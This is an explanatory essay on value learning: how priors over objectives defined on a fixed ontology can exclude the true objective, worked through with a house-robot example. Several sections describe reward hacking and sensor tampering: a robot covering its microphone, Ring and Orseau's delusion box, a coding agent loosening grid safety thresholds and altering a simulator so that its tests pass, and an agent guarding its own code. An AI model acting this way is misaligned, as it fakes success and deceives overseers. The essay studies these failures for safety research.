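# Priors over objectives defined on a fixed ontology that may exclude the true objective

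## What is a prior over objectives, and on what are the objectives defined?

In value learning, designers give an AI system a set of candidate goals rather than a single goal, and assign a probability to each. The system revises these probabilities as it gathers evidence about what people want. The initial probabilities are the prior over objectives. The approach is attractive because people who cannot state what they want can often still supply evidence of it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this with image recognition, where nobody can write a good rule by hand for spotting a cat in a video, but a system can learn to spot cats from labelled examples.

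Every candidate goal, however, is a function of some input, such as a reward signal, a camera image, a list of measurements or the states of a world model. The designers fix this input before any learning starts. If it cannot represent something that people care about, no candidate can depend on it. People's true goal is then missing from the set of candidates, and no evidence can add it.

### Utilities, outcomes and ontologies

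The candidate goals are utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an action can usually lead to several outcomes, decision theorists rank actions by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome | A) × U(outcome), summed over the outcomes.

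In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. A system that had learned only the order of people's preferences would not yet have enough information to choose under uncertainty.

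An outcome in this theory is a set of possibilities. The outcomes divide Ω, the set of all ways the world could be, so that each possibility falls into exactly one outcome. "Getting wet" covers many possible afternoons. The rain ruins the walker's phone in some of them and not in others, but a utility function on the three outcomes gives them all the same number. That does no harm if the walker drew up the list of outcomes and has no phone to worry about. A designer who draws up the list for someone else can be less sure that the differences it ignores don't matter to that person.

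A system's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. The outcome space, written X, is the set of outcomes to which the candidate objectives assign numbers. The true objective, U\*, is the utility function over Ω that the people concerned would want the system to pursue. Assuming that there is exactly one such function is an idealisation. For instance, if utility measures individual preference, there is no clear way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. But the difficulty with ontologies arises even for a single owner with perfectly definite preferences.

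Take a house robot whose ontology records only whether the floor is clean or dirty. Its owner also cares whether the dog is well or hurt, and U\* has these values:

| | Dog well | Dog hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Floor clean | 1 | 0.1 |
| Floor dirty | 0.6 | 0 |

Ω has four members here, and X has two. The robot has three plans. Fast cleaning always cleans the floor but hurts the dog with probability 0.9, so its true expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Careful cleaning succeeds with probability 0.9 and never hurts the dog, so its true expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. Doing nothing leaves the floor dirty and the dog well, which has a utility of 0.6, so the owner would much rather the robot did nothing than cleaned fast.

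### Priors and evidence

A prior is a probability assignment before some piece of evidence, and a posterior is the assignment after it. The rule that connects them is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents as a requirement of rationality: on becoming certain of E, and of nothing else, replace the probability of each hypothesis by its earlier probability given E. For a candidate objective U, Bayes' theorem turns this into

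P(U | E) = P(U) × P(E | U) / P(E).

Suppose the robot has two candidate objectives. One assigns 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty floor, and the other assigns the reverse. Each has a prior probability of 0.5. The owner asks the robot to mop the kitchen. If the designers' model of the owner gives that request probability 0.9 under the first objective and 0.1 under the second, the posterior probability is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

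The support of a prior is the set of candidates to which it gives positive probability. For a continuous family, it is the set of candidates whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. The support of the robot's prior contains two functions. U\* is not one of them, and no function on X could be U\*, because U\* gives a clean floor 1 or 0.1 depending on the state of the dog. U\* therefore has a prior probability of zero, so by Bayes' theorem its posterior probability is also zero.

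### Dewey's value learner

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gives the standard formal statement of the idea. It defines value learners as agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided that the designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

He started from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and observes in alternation and each observation contains a number, the reward. The agent picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Dewey objected that such an agent has only one final goal, reward itself, and serves human goals only while they happen to be the way to get it. Everything else in the agent's record of actions and observations, its interaction history, counts for nothing. So he replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function U that takes the whole history h as its input. That allows many more goals, but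 the designers must now write U out in full beforehand. His last step was to replace the single U with a pool of utility functions and a probability for each, given the history. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action y that maximises

Σₕ P₁(h | past, y) × [ Σᵤ U(h) × P₂(U | h) ],

where the outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over the pool.

The inner part of the formula evaluates one complete history h, which runs to the end of the agent's life. Each utility function in the pool assigns h a score, and the agent averages the scores, weighting each function by its probability given everything in h. The agent then averages over histories, weighting each by its probability given the past and the action y. Since h includes observations that the agent has not yet made, the agent judges each future by the evidence about goals that this future would contain.

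The designers use P₂ to state what counts as evidence. *Value loading*, a wiki article credited to Dewey, gives the example of an AI that trusts its programmers completely. For this AI, a utility function that ranks cake above death has probability 1 of being correct in a world where the programmers have said that cake is better than death, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite.

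### The two choices

Dewey ended his 2011 paper by warning that the framework is not a full design, because choosing the pool of utility functions and their probabilities is crucial and far from trivial. These two choices are separate, though *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, combines them in a single research question about what kind of prior to use over what kind of value functions. The wiki article divides them into three problems: how to represent possible worlds, how to represent utility functions over those worlds, and how probable it is that a given function is correct. Soares raises the first problem when he considers training data. An image classifier sorts images, but a value learner has to sort outcomes, so he asks what outcomes are and in what format anyone would record them.

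The designer chooses the domain first, and no choice of probabilities can repair a bad domain, because an average of functions on X is another function on X. A commenter on the wiki article similarly observed that once the weights in its formula depend only on the world, the weighted sum of utility functions is just a complicated way of writing one utility function over worlds. So for any given evidence, a value learner ranks its plans exactly as an agent with one fixed utility function on the same domain would.

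For the house robot, any candidate objective, and any average of candidates, assigns some utility a to a clean floor and b to a dirty one. A plan's expected utility is therefore b + (a − b) × P(clean), where P(clean) is 1 for fast cleaning, 0.9 for careful cleaning and 0 for doing nothing. If a is greater than b, fast cleaning ranks first. If b is greater, doing nothing ranks first, and if they are equal, all three plans tie. The prior and the evidence determine only which of these rankings the robot uses, so careful cleaning, the best plan by a wide margin, never ranks first alone.

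### Domains in use

The narrowest domain in common use is the reward channel. Candidate objectives defined on it can differ in how they weigh early reward against late reward, but in little else. Dewey gives the example of an agent approximating AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner, which could get high reward by altering its surroundings so that rewards arrive whether or not anyone's goals are met. Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent system of this type to behave as intended only until it gains decisive control of the channel.

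Dewey's domain is the interaction history, which contains everything the agent does and observes, including its rewards. He argued that a well-designed function of this history could value events beyond the agent's sensors by inferring them from local observations. A single camera frame is a much more limited domain, since it omits what is behind the camera and what happened a minute ago. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this kind of domain in a thought experiment about a humanoid robot whose reward function is a neural network that maps images to numbers.

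Designers can also define objectives on a short list of features. Soares imagines describing each situation by three numbers: how many human-shaped objects seem to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had suggested training a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures and then having a powerful system maximise recognised happiness. That goal depends only on the first number, and Soares points out that an easy way to raise it is to build enormous numbers of small animatronic figures. Hibbard later accepted the criticism. A prior over many functions of the count would have had the same flaw, because the count doesn't distinguish people from figures.

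A richer option is for the designers to build in a simulator or other world model, with candidate objectives that score its states. Soares gives the example of a system whose programmers want it to make diamond. They have an atomic model of physics, so they label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. He also describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell that shows how much a built-in model can leave out. A genetic algorithm designing an oscillating circuit on a real board used the printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had worked on an abstract model of the board with every feature that people thought relevant.

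Many objectives of current language systems are defined on text. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent for which an outcome is a sequence of future prompts, ingested data and logs. Its rewards might come from unit tests, human ratings or a written constitution. In their example, the agent maintains an energy grid's software, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. It can reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator.

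### A prior over every function on a fixed set

The same paper has a prior about as wide as a prior on one domain can be. Marklund and colleagues fix a countable set of outcomes and consider all real-valued functions on that set. The true reward function is a random member of this collection, with values between −1 and 1. Their agent differs in form from Dewey's because it maximises a proxy that the designers give it. But their main proof begins with proxies that equal the expected true reward given the proxy, and a value learner also maximises an expected true reward.

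They worry about how much information the designers must convey. They prove that, under certain conditions, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits about the true reward if an agent that knows its environment is to perform above a safety threshold V. Here p is the best average chance, over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, and D measures how far V lies above a baseline close to what an agent achieves by optimising an arbitrary reward. With V at 0.5, the baseline at 0.01 and p at one in a million (figures chosen only for illustration), the bound is about 2.3 million bits. The theorem relies on the strong assumption that rewards are independent from one outcome to the next, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other.

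This difficulty arises even though the collection is assumed to contain the true reward. This is a strong assumption. In the coding example, an outcome is a record of observations, so if two states of the real grid leave the same record, every function in the collection of "all" reward functions gives them the same reward.

To let the agent generalise, Marklund and colleagues then suppose that it knows a way to sort the outcomes into cells within which the true reward is constant. A designer who picks a coarse ontology likewise assumes that nothing people care about varies within a cell. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this assumption ever holds exactly.

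## When does an ontology leave out the true objective?

Every ontology treats some different worlds as the same, so it sorts worlds into cells like those in Marklund and colleagues' second model. The coarse-graining map φ sends each world in Ω to the point of X that represents it, and worlds sent to the same point share a cell. For the house robot, φ sends both "floor clean, dog well" and "floor clean, dog hurt" to "clean".

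A candidate objective is a function u on X, so it gives a world ω the number u(φ(ω)). The true objective is expressible if some u gives every world its true value:

U\*(ω) = u(φ(ω)) for every ω in Ω, or U\* = u∘φ for short.

U\* can be written as u∘φ for some function u exactly when U\* is constant on each set of worlds that φ merges. If U\* = u∘φ, then any two worlds that φ sends to the same point x have the same utility, u(x). Conversely, if merged worlds always have equal utility, we can define u(x) as the utility shared by the worlds that φ sends to x.

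One pair of merged worlds with different utilities is enough to show that U\* is not expressible. Showing that U\* is expressible is much harder, because a designer would have to rule out every such pair, including pairs that differ in ways nobody has thought of. The test does not depend on the prior or the evidence.

### Four obstacles and their repairs

The house robot fails the test because its domain X does not distinguish a well dog from a hurt one. A wider prior over functions on X does not help. Suppose the designers replace the robot's two candidates with every function on X and weight each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Every program still receives only "clean" or "dirty" as input and must return the same number whenever the input is the same. A utility function on Ω can assign a different number to each of the four worlds, but a function on X must assign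 one number to both clean-floor worlds and one number to both dirty-floor worlds. U\* does not fit this pattern, so the prior still excludes it. The designers need a new input, such as a sensor for the dog or the robot's full interaction history.

Suppose they add the dog sensor. X now has four points, φ merges nothing, and U\* is expressible. It may still lie outside the class of functions that the designers allow. Let F be 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and let D be 1 if the dog is well and 0 if it is hurt. Then

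U\* = 0.1F + 0.6D + 0.3FD.

The last term is an interaction, because the owner values a clean floor more when the dog is well. If the designers allow only linear utilities, of the form a + bF + cD, no candidate contains this term.

Linear rewards are still common in robotics. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) both model a person's reward as a weighted sum of features, and the second assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features, which may be hand-crafted, learned or drawn from a language model. A less obvious restriction is to let the reward depend only on the current state and action, and have the agent add up rewards over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no such reward can express certain tasks. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible and construct a reward if it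 is. These algorithms assume that the environment is finite and that the designer knows both the environment and how the agent represents states, so they don't help when that representation omits a distinction and the designer hasn't noticed.

A restricted function class can do much less harm than a missing distinction. The linear utility closest to U\* is −0.075 + 0.25F + 0.75D, which is never off by more than 0.075. It scores careful cleaning at 0.9, doing nothing at 0.675 and fast cleaning at 0.25, so the robot correctly chooses careful cleaning. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found a similarly mild effect in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*. In their simulated building with eight zones, one system set the insulation and airflow, and inferred the reward of a second system, the climate controller, from its behaviour. The controller's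 true reward contained products of the temperature deviations in different zones, but the first system's model of that reward allowed only squares of the deviations. The first system's return stayed between −128.40 and −129.45, compared with −129.59 when its model could match the true reward. This is weak evidence about value learners, because the first system was maximising its own known reward and used the inferred one only to predict how the controller would respond.

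U\* can also belong to the allowed class but have a prior probability of zero. The designers might feel sure that nobody cares more about a pet than a clean floor, and exclude every utility that ranks a dirty floor and an unhurt dog above a clean floor and a hurt dog. This would exclude U\*, which gives the first outcome 0.6 and the second 0.1. Such exclusions usually enter the prior as background knowledge. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives as examples the knowledge that a reward cannot depend on certain features, or that it depends only on the state at the end of an episode. Correct exclusions leave the learner with fewer candidates to tell apart. To fix a wrong one, the designers have to change the prior, but they don't need a new sensor or a new type of function.

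Data alone can help only if U\* is in the prior's support, even with a low weight. Suppose U\* starts at odds of one to a million against a single rival, and the owner makes independent requests that are each nine times as likely under U\* as under the rival. After seven requests, the odds are 9⁷ to a million, or about 4.8 to 1, and U\* has a probability of 0.83. The requests have to bear on the difference between the two candidates. If the candidates disagree only about the dog, requests to mop the kitchen may not distinguish them.

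A rich domain can still require a prohibitive amount of data. Marklund and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent across cells, their information bound has the same form in the model with cells, except that p is now an agent's best average chance of reaching a chosen cell. In a deterministic environment where the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, p is no larger than it was for single outcomes, so generalising within cells doesn't reduce the required number of bits.

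In practice, it can be unclear whether a system lacks a distinction or only a function. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Dragan, 2018) describes a robot whose user pushes it because she wants it to stay farther from her, a preference that none of its candidate objectives includes. If the robot's state contains her position, the designers can compute the distance and add it as a feature. If the robot cannot locate her, they have to add a sensor first.

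### Why no floor utility picks careful cleaning

Careful cleaning never ranks first alone, because every floor utility makes a plan's value linear in P(clean). Suppose the robot instead cleans fast with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1. This lottery leaves the floor clean with probability 0.9, the same as careful cleaning, so every floor utility scores the two equally. But the lottery's true expected utility is 0.231, while careful cleaning's is 0.96. Mixing candidate utilities makes no difference, because their average is also a single function on the same domain. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows the same for reward functions on histories.

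The same linearity appears when an agent acts over many steps. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write the value of a policy as a sum over states and actions of the reward for each state-action pair, multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. If a reward function can distinguish only between certain groups of state-action pairs, it must give equal value to any two policies with the same total count for each group.

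### Averaging over what is missing

A designer who knows that the state of the floor leaves things out may still hope it is enough to give each floor state the mean true utility of the worlds it covers. Training a model with squared-error loss to predict the owner's ratings from the floor state would give the same numbers, since the mean rating for each state minimizes that loss.

Suppose that in past data the dog was well 95% of the time, whatever the state of the floor. A clean floor then gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955, and a dirty floor gets 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57.

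| Plan | P(clean) | Score from the averages | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cleaning | 1 | 0.955 | 0.19 |
| Careful cleaning | 0.9 | 0.9165 | 0.96 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0.57 | 0.6 |

The robot cleans fast, and the owner is 0.77 worse off than under careful cleaning. The averages were accurate for past behaviour, but when the floor is clean, the dog is well only 10% of the time under fast cleaning, compared with 95% before. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), bad proxies usually arise this way, when designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture the true objective under some base distribution of behaviour and the agent then behaves differently.

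Retraining doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot cleans fast for a month and the designers refit the value of a clean floor to the new data. That value drops to 0.19, the value of a dirty floor stays at 0.57, and the robot stops cleaning. From then on it sees only dirty floors with a healthy dog, so the value of a dirty floor rises to 0.6 and the robot keeps doing nothing. Doing nothing is better than fast cleaning but 0.36 worse than careful cleaning.

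Economists use the same kind of average deliberately. A firm that wants to know the long-term effect of a change can't wait for it, so it uses historical data to predict the long-term outcome from short-term ones, and applies this prediction, called a surrogate index, to the customers who received the change. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states what this requires beyond a sound experiment. Under the *surrogacy* assumption, once we know the short-term outcomes and the background variables, knowing who received the change tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome. Under *comparability*, the long-term outcome depends on the short-term ones in the same way in both the experiment and the historical data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which applies the method to customer retention and revenue, notes that comparability fails if this relationship changes between the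 two datasets.

For the house robot, the cleaning plan is the change, the floor is the short-term outcome and the owner's utility is the long-term outcome. Surrogacy fails badly, because a clean floor is worth 0.19 on average after fast cleaning and 1 after careful cleaning. According to *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026), the bias in the estimate depends on this kind of association between the treatment and the outcome, which remains after conditioning on the surrogates. Comparability could fail separately. If the owner replaced a sturdy old dog with a puppy that sleeps on the kitchen floor, the old averages would be wrong even if the robot never changed its plans.

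The usual remedy is to include more short-term outcomes, which amounts to enlarging X. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this makes surrogacy easier to defend, but there is a second way to fail. Even if the whole effect of a change runs through the short-term outcomes, an unobserved factor may influence both them and the long-term outcome. The estimate is then biased, and a firm could see short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls.

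### How large the error can be

The damage depends on how much U\* varies among the worlds that φ merges. The spread of a merged set is its highest true utility minus its lowest, and δ is the largest spread. The clean-floor worlds have a spread of 0.9 and the dirty-floor worlds 0.6, so δ is 0.9.

A function on X assigns one number to each merged set. The number with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint between the highest and lowest utilities in the set, and its worst-case error is half the difference between them. The best expressible approximation therefore has a worst-case error of δ/2. For the robot, that approximation assigns 0.55 to a clean floor and 0.3 to a dirty one, with a worst-case error of 0.45.

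Now suppose the robot maximises this approximation. Let q be the plan that is truly best and p the plan that the robot picks. A plan's score and its true expected utility differ by at most δ/2, and p scores at least as high as q, so

true value of q ≤ score of q + δ/2 ≤ score of p + δ/2 ≤ true value of p + δ.

Optimising the best expressible approximation thus loses at most δ. The midpoints assign 0.55 to fast cleaning and 0.525 to careful cleaning, so the robot again cleans fast and loses 0.77, which is within the limit of 0.9. The loss can come very close to the limit. A plan that always cleans the floor and always hurts the dog is worth 0.1, and a plan that cleans with probability 0.999 and never hurts the dog is worth 0.9996. The robot would choose the first plan and lose 0.8996.

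This bound is reassuring only when δ is small, and over long horizons it must be very small. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that plans over many steps and merges states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε. The agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from repeating the choice at every step, since *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) for a single such choice followed by optimal play. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound for the full policy is informative only if ε is below 0.005.

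In some settings δ has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L attributes, all of which a person wants more of, and a robot whose objective includes only J < L of them. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the robot can raise an included attribute by lowering an omitted one. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with each at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

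They also prove that optimising the incomplete objective can eventually take true utility below any given level. The proof's main assumptions are that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This robot gains by reducing the unmentioned attributes, whereas the dog's injuries were a side effect of fast cleaning. Averages from past behaviour are a particularly poor guide here, because nobody in the past was optimising against those attributes.

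### When the omission is harmless

The robot can choose well without knowing U\*, as long as it ranks its available plans correctly. For example, if fast cleaning were not available, a utility of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one would rank careful cleaning above doing nothing, as U\* does.

More generally, an omission is harmless if, for each state of X, the missing variable has the same distribution under every available plan. Assigning each state its average utility then gives every plan its true expected utility. This holds if the robot cannot influence the missing variable and the variable is unrelated to X. If the dog lives next door and is hurt 5% of the time whatever happens to the floor, then 0.955 and 0.57 are the right values, and the robot should clean fast.

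It also holds if X determines the missing variable in every world the robot can reach. Suppose the owner of a robot with no dust sensor cares about dust in the air as well as the floor. If every plan that cleans the floor also clears the air, and every plan that leaves the floor dirty leaves the air dusty, then no plan leads to a clean floor with dusty air. The owner's utility function fails the factoring test on Ω but passes on the worlds the robot can reach.

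Leaving out a feature that the robot does not influence can still do harm when U\* has an interaction term. Suppose the dog is hurt on half of all days, whatever the robot does. A plan that cleans only on days when the dog is well has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A plan that cleans only on days when the dog is hurt has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. Neither plan affects the dog and both have a P(clean) of 0.5, so any utility defined only on the floor gives them the same expected value. If U\* were the sum of a floor term and a dog term, the dog term would add the same amount to both plans and the omission would do no harm.

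Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a corresponding safe case, in which the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designers can then use the person's true utility, with those values filled in, as the objective, and any gain on it is a true gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes alone. Their model also allows a weaker guarantee for changes that stay close enough to the starting state. A gain on the objective is then a true gain if the objective covers the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource and the robot wastes nothing.

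A harmless omission can become harmful when the robot gains a new policy. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward *hackable* if some available policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never scores one combination above another that is truly worth more, but rewarding only the attic is hackable, because it puts the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If every randomised policy is available, no such proxy exists.

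They acknowledge that this standard is strict, perhaps too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve policies that training would be very unlikely to find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change and neglects the dishes. So failing to meet the standard doesn't mean that harm will follow, but the designer then needs some reason to think that the robot won't find the plans on which the proxy and U\* disagree.

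## Can a utility over observations express a goal about the world?

Most agents with sensors can change what they perceive without changing the world, and a proxy and U\* can assign different values to a plan that does this. How much this matters depends on what the objective takes as input.

The narrowest input to a utility over observations is a reward signal. Suppose the owner of a house robot presses a button to reward it whenever the floor is clean and the dog is well. No function of the rewards can distinguish a world in which the owner pressed the button from one in which the robot pressed it.

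A single observation, such as a camera frame or a page of text, contains more, but the agent may still be able to fake it. The dog sensor in the earlier example always showed the dog's true state, but real sensors are less direct. Suppose the robot has a microphone, which it can cover with a cloth. A hurt dog yelps with probability 0.8, and a healthy dog makes a similar sound with its squeaky toy with probability 0.1. Under any utility over the final observation that ranks "clean and silent" above everything else, the robot covers the microphone and cleans fast. This policy has a true value of only 0.19, but it produces "clean and silent" every time, while careful cleaning does so with probability 0.81 if the microphone is uncovered and 0.9 if it is covered.

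A full interaction history records both the cloth and the silence that followed, so a function of the history can discount that silence. Such functions can represent a very wide range of goals about the world, but only if they encode correct beliefs about what the agent's actions and observations indicate.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the general form of the covered microphone. They place a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of its environment. One part of each action acts on the environment as usual, and the other is a program that the box applies to the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged. The agents are variants of AIXI with unlimited computing power, but they have to learn that the box exists, and p is the probability they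 assign to its existence.

Consider an agent that maximises reward, where the reward is part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1. If the box exists, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step, so using the box is worth at least p per step. Suppose that without using the box the agent would expect an average reward of r̄ in a world that contains one. In a world without a box, it can expect at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), and the agent prefers the box once

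p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time p passes 2/3. If the average is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The agent may well switch earlier, since the argument assumes that trying the box earns nothing if it doesn't exist. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can raise p as high as necessary.

Their second agent has a goal instead of a reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 when its sequence of observations satisfies the goal, halved for every step of delay. Suppose the box could display a satisfying sequence in 2 steps, while achieving the goal in the environment takes 10. Using the box is worth at least p/4 and doing the work is worth at most 1/1024, so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/256. Replacing reward with a goal doesn't help, because the agent still evaluates only its observations. If achieving the goal takes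 no more steps than faking it, the threshold rises to 1, and under this argument the agent has no reason to cheat.

The reward-seeker needs to overwrite only the reward in its observations, so it remains well informed about the world, whereas the goal-seeker has to replace the observations themselves and can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau also consider two other agents. One tries to predict its next observation, so it programs the box to output something predictable. The other tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Only this last agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from observations that it wrote itself. But Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this agent's utility function is very specialised, so it is little help to a designer who wants clean floors.

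Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and their arguments for learning agents leave gaps. They argue more carefully about the case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified version where the only alternative program always sets the reward to 0, an optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its own code intact. The box guarantees full reward as long as the original code runs, so the agent only has to protect that code. Although it has no interest in the floor or the dog, it has a reason to act on anything that might modify its code.

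Designers might try to block such behaviour by protecting the rule that computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, and give separate design principles for each. The house robot with the cloth tampers with the input. Its scoring rule is unchanged, but gives a high score to a misleading observation.

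### What a full history adds

The goal-seeker's utility depends only on its observations, although the history also contains its actions, including the programs it sent to the box. Dewey, writing in the same year, argued that a well-designed function of the whole history would give no credit for observations from sensors the agent has tampered with.

Even without the microphone, the designers can make the house robot rank its plans correctly if X consists of the plan and the final state of the floor. They can score "fast, clean" at 0.19, "careful, clean" at 1, and both "careful, dirty" and "nothing, dirty" at 0.6. The three plans then get their true expected utilities of 0.19, 0.96 and 0.6, so careful cleaning ranks first. No function of the floor alone could produce that ranking. Including the plan works because each point of X then belongs to a single plan, so the right average for that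 point no longer depends on which plan the robot picks.

The score of 0.19 is an average over a dog that is well 10% of the time and hurt 90% of the time. With the microphone, the robot can refine this average after the fact. By Bayes' theorem, the histories that begin with fast cleaning should have these scores:

| History | Probability that the dog is hurt | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
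| Fast, microphone uncovered, clean, yelp or squeak | 0.986 | 0.11 |
| Fast, microphone uncovered, clean, silence | 0.667 | 0.40 |
| Fast, microphone covered, clean, silence | 0.9 | 0.19 |

With the microphone uncovered, the robot hears a sound with probability 0.73 and silence with probability 0.27. The average of the first two scores, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.19, the same as the score with the microphone covered, so the robot gains nothing by covering it. A function that ignored the cloth would give silence 0.40 even with the microphone covered, and the robot could then raise its expected score from 0.19 to 0.40 by covering it, without making the dog any safer.

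It helps that the designers of this robot know which action covers the microphone. Ring and Orseau's agents don't initially know that part of each action reprograms their observations. In a case like theirs, the utility function has to include a way to test from the history whether the sensors are reliable. The test might check, for instance, whether the microphone recorded anything when the owner rang the doorbell.

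Dewey made his claim on the condition that the function can distinguish all outcomes that people value differently. Read literally, this is the factoring test with histories as X, and the house robot fails it. A hurt dog that stays quiet and a healthy dog that stays quiet leave the same history, but their true utilities are 0.1 and 1, and the score of 0.40 is right for neither. The plans still get the right expected utilities, so the condition is stricter than necessary for choosing a plan.

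### Expected reward in place of unperceived reward

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, states the general result. She considers agents that care about things they may never perceive, such as a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa and never learns whom she saved. The environment has hidden states, each with a reward. The agent has a set of hypotheses about how the environment works and which states are rewarded, and a prior over them. After each history h, we can replace the actual reward by its expected value given that history:

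perceived reward(h) = E[reward of the current state | h].

This replacement preserves expected utility for every policy. Each policy produces a probability distribution over histories, and averaging the perceived reward over that distribution gives the expected actual reward, just as 0.11 and 0.40 averaged to 0.19. An agent that maximises perceived reward therefore ranks all policies in the same order as one that maximises actual reward under the same prior.

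The replacement does not preserve Bayesian regret, the average amount by which an agent falls short of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the beginning. Learning theorists use it to measure how well an agent learns. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that has two actions and always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to reward 1 and the second to reward 0, and under the other, the rewards are swapped. No experiment can therefore reveal which hypothesis is true.

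Suppose both hypotheses start with probability 1/2. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward is 0.5 per round, while a reference agent that knows the truth gets 1, so the regret is 0.5 per round forever. If we compute regret from perceived reward instead, every action counts as 0.5, even for the reference agent, which knows the actual reward. The regret is then zero, so by this measure the agent performs perfectly, although it gets half of what it could get and will never improve.

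A designer who measured success by perceived reward would miss this failure. Kosoy also points out that the perceived reward is a more complicated function than the original, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to maximise it.

Both the guarantee and its failure are relative to the agent's own prior. The replacement preserves expected utility as calculated under that prior. If the prior is wrong about the environment, the perceived reward reflects the same error in how it values histories, and the policy with the highest perceived reward may actually perform poorly.

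### The world model inside each score

This is the weak point of the score of 0.19, which combines what the owner wants with an estimate, h, of how often fast cleaning hurts the dog. The score of "fast, clean" is 1 − 0.9h, so fast cleaning would outrank careful cleaning if the designers put h below about 0.044. They might easily do so if they had tested the robot only with sturdy dogs.

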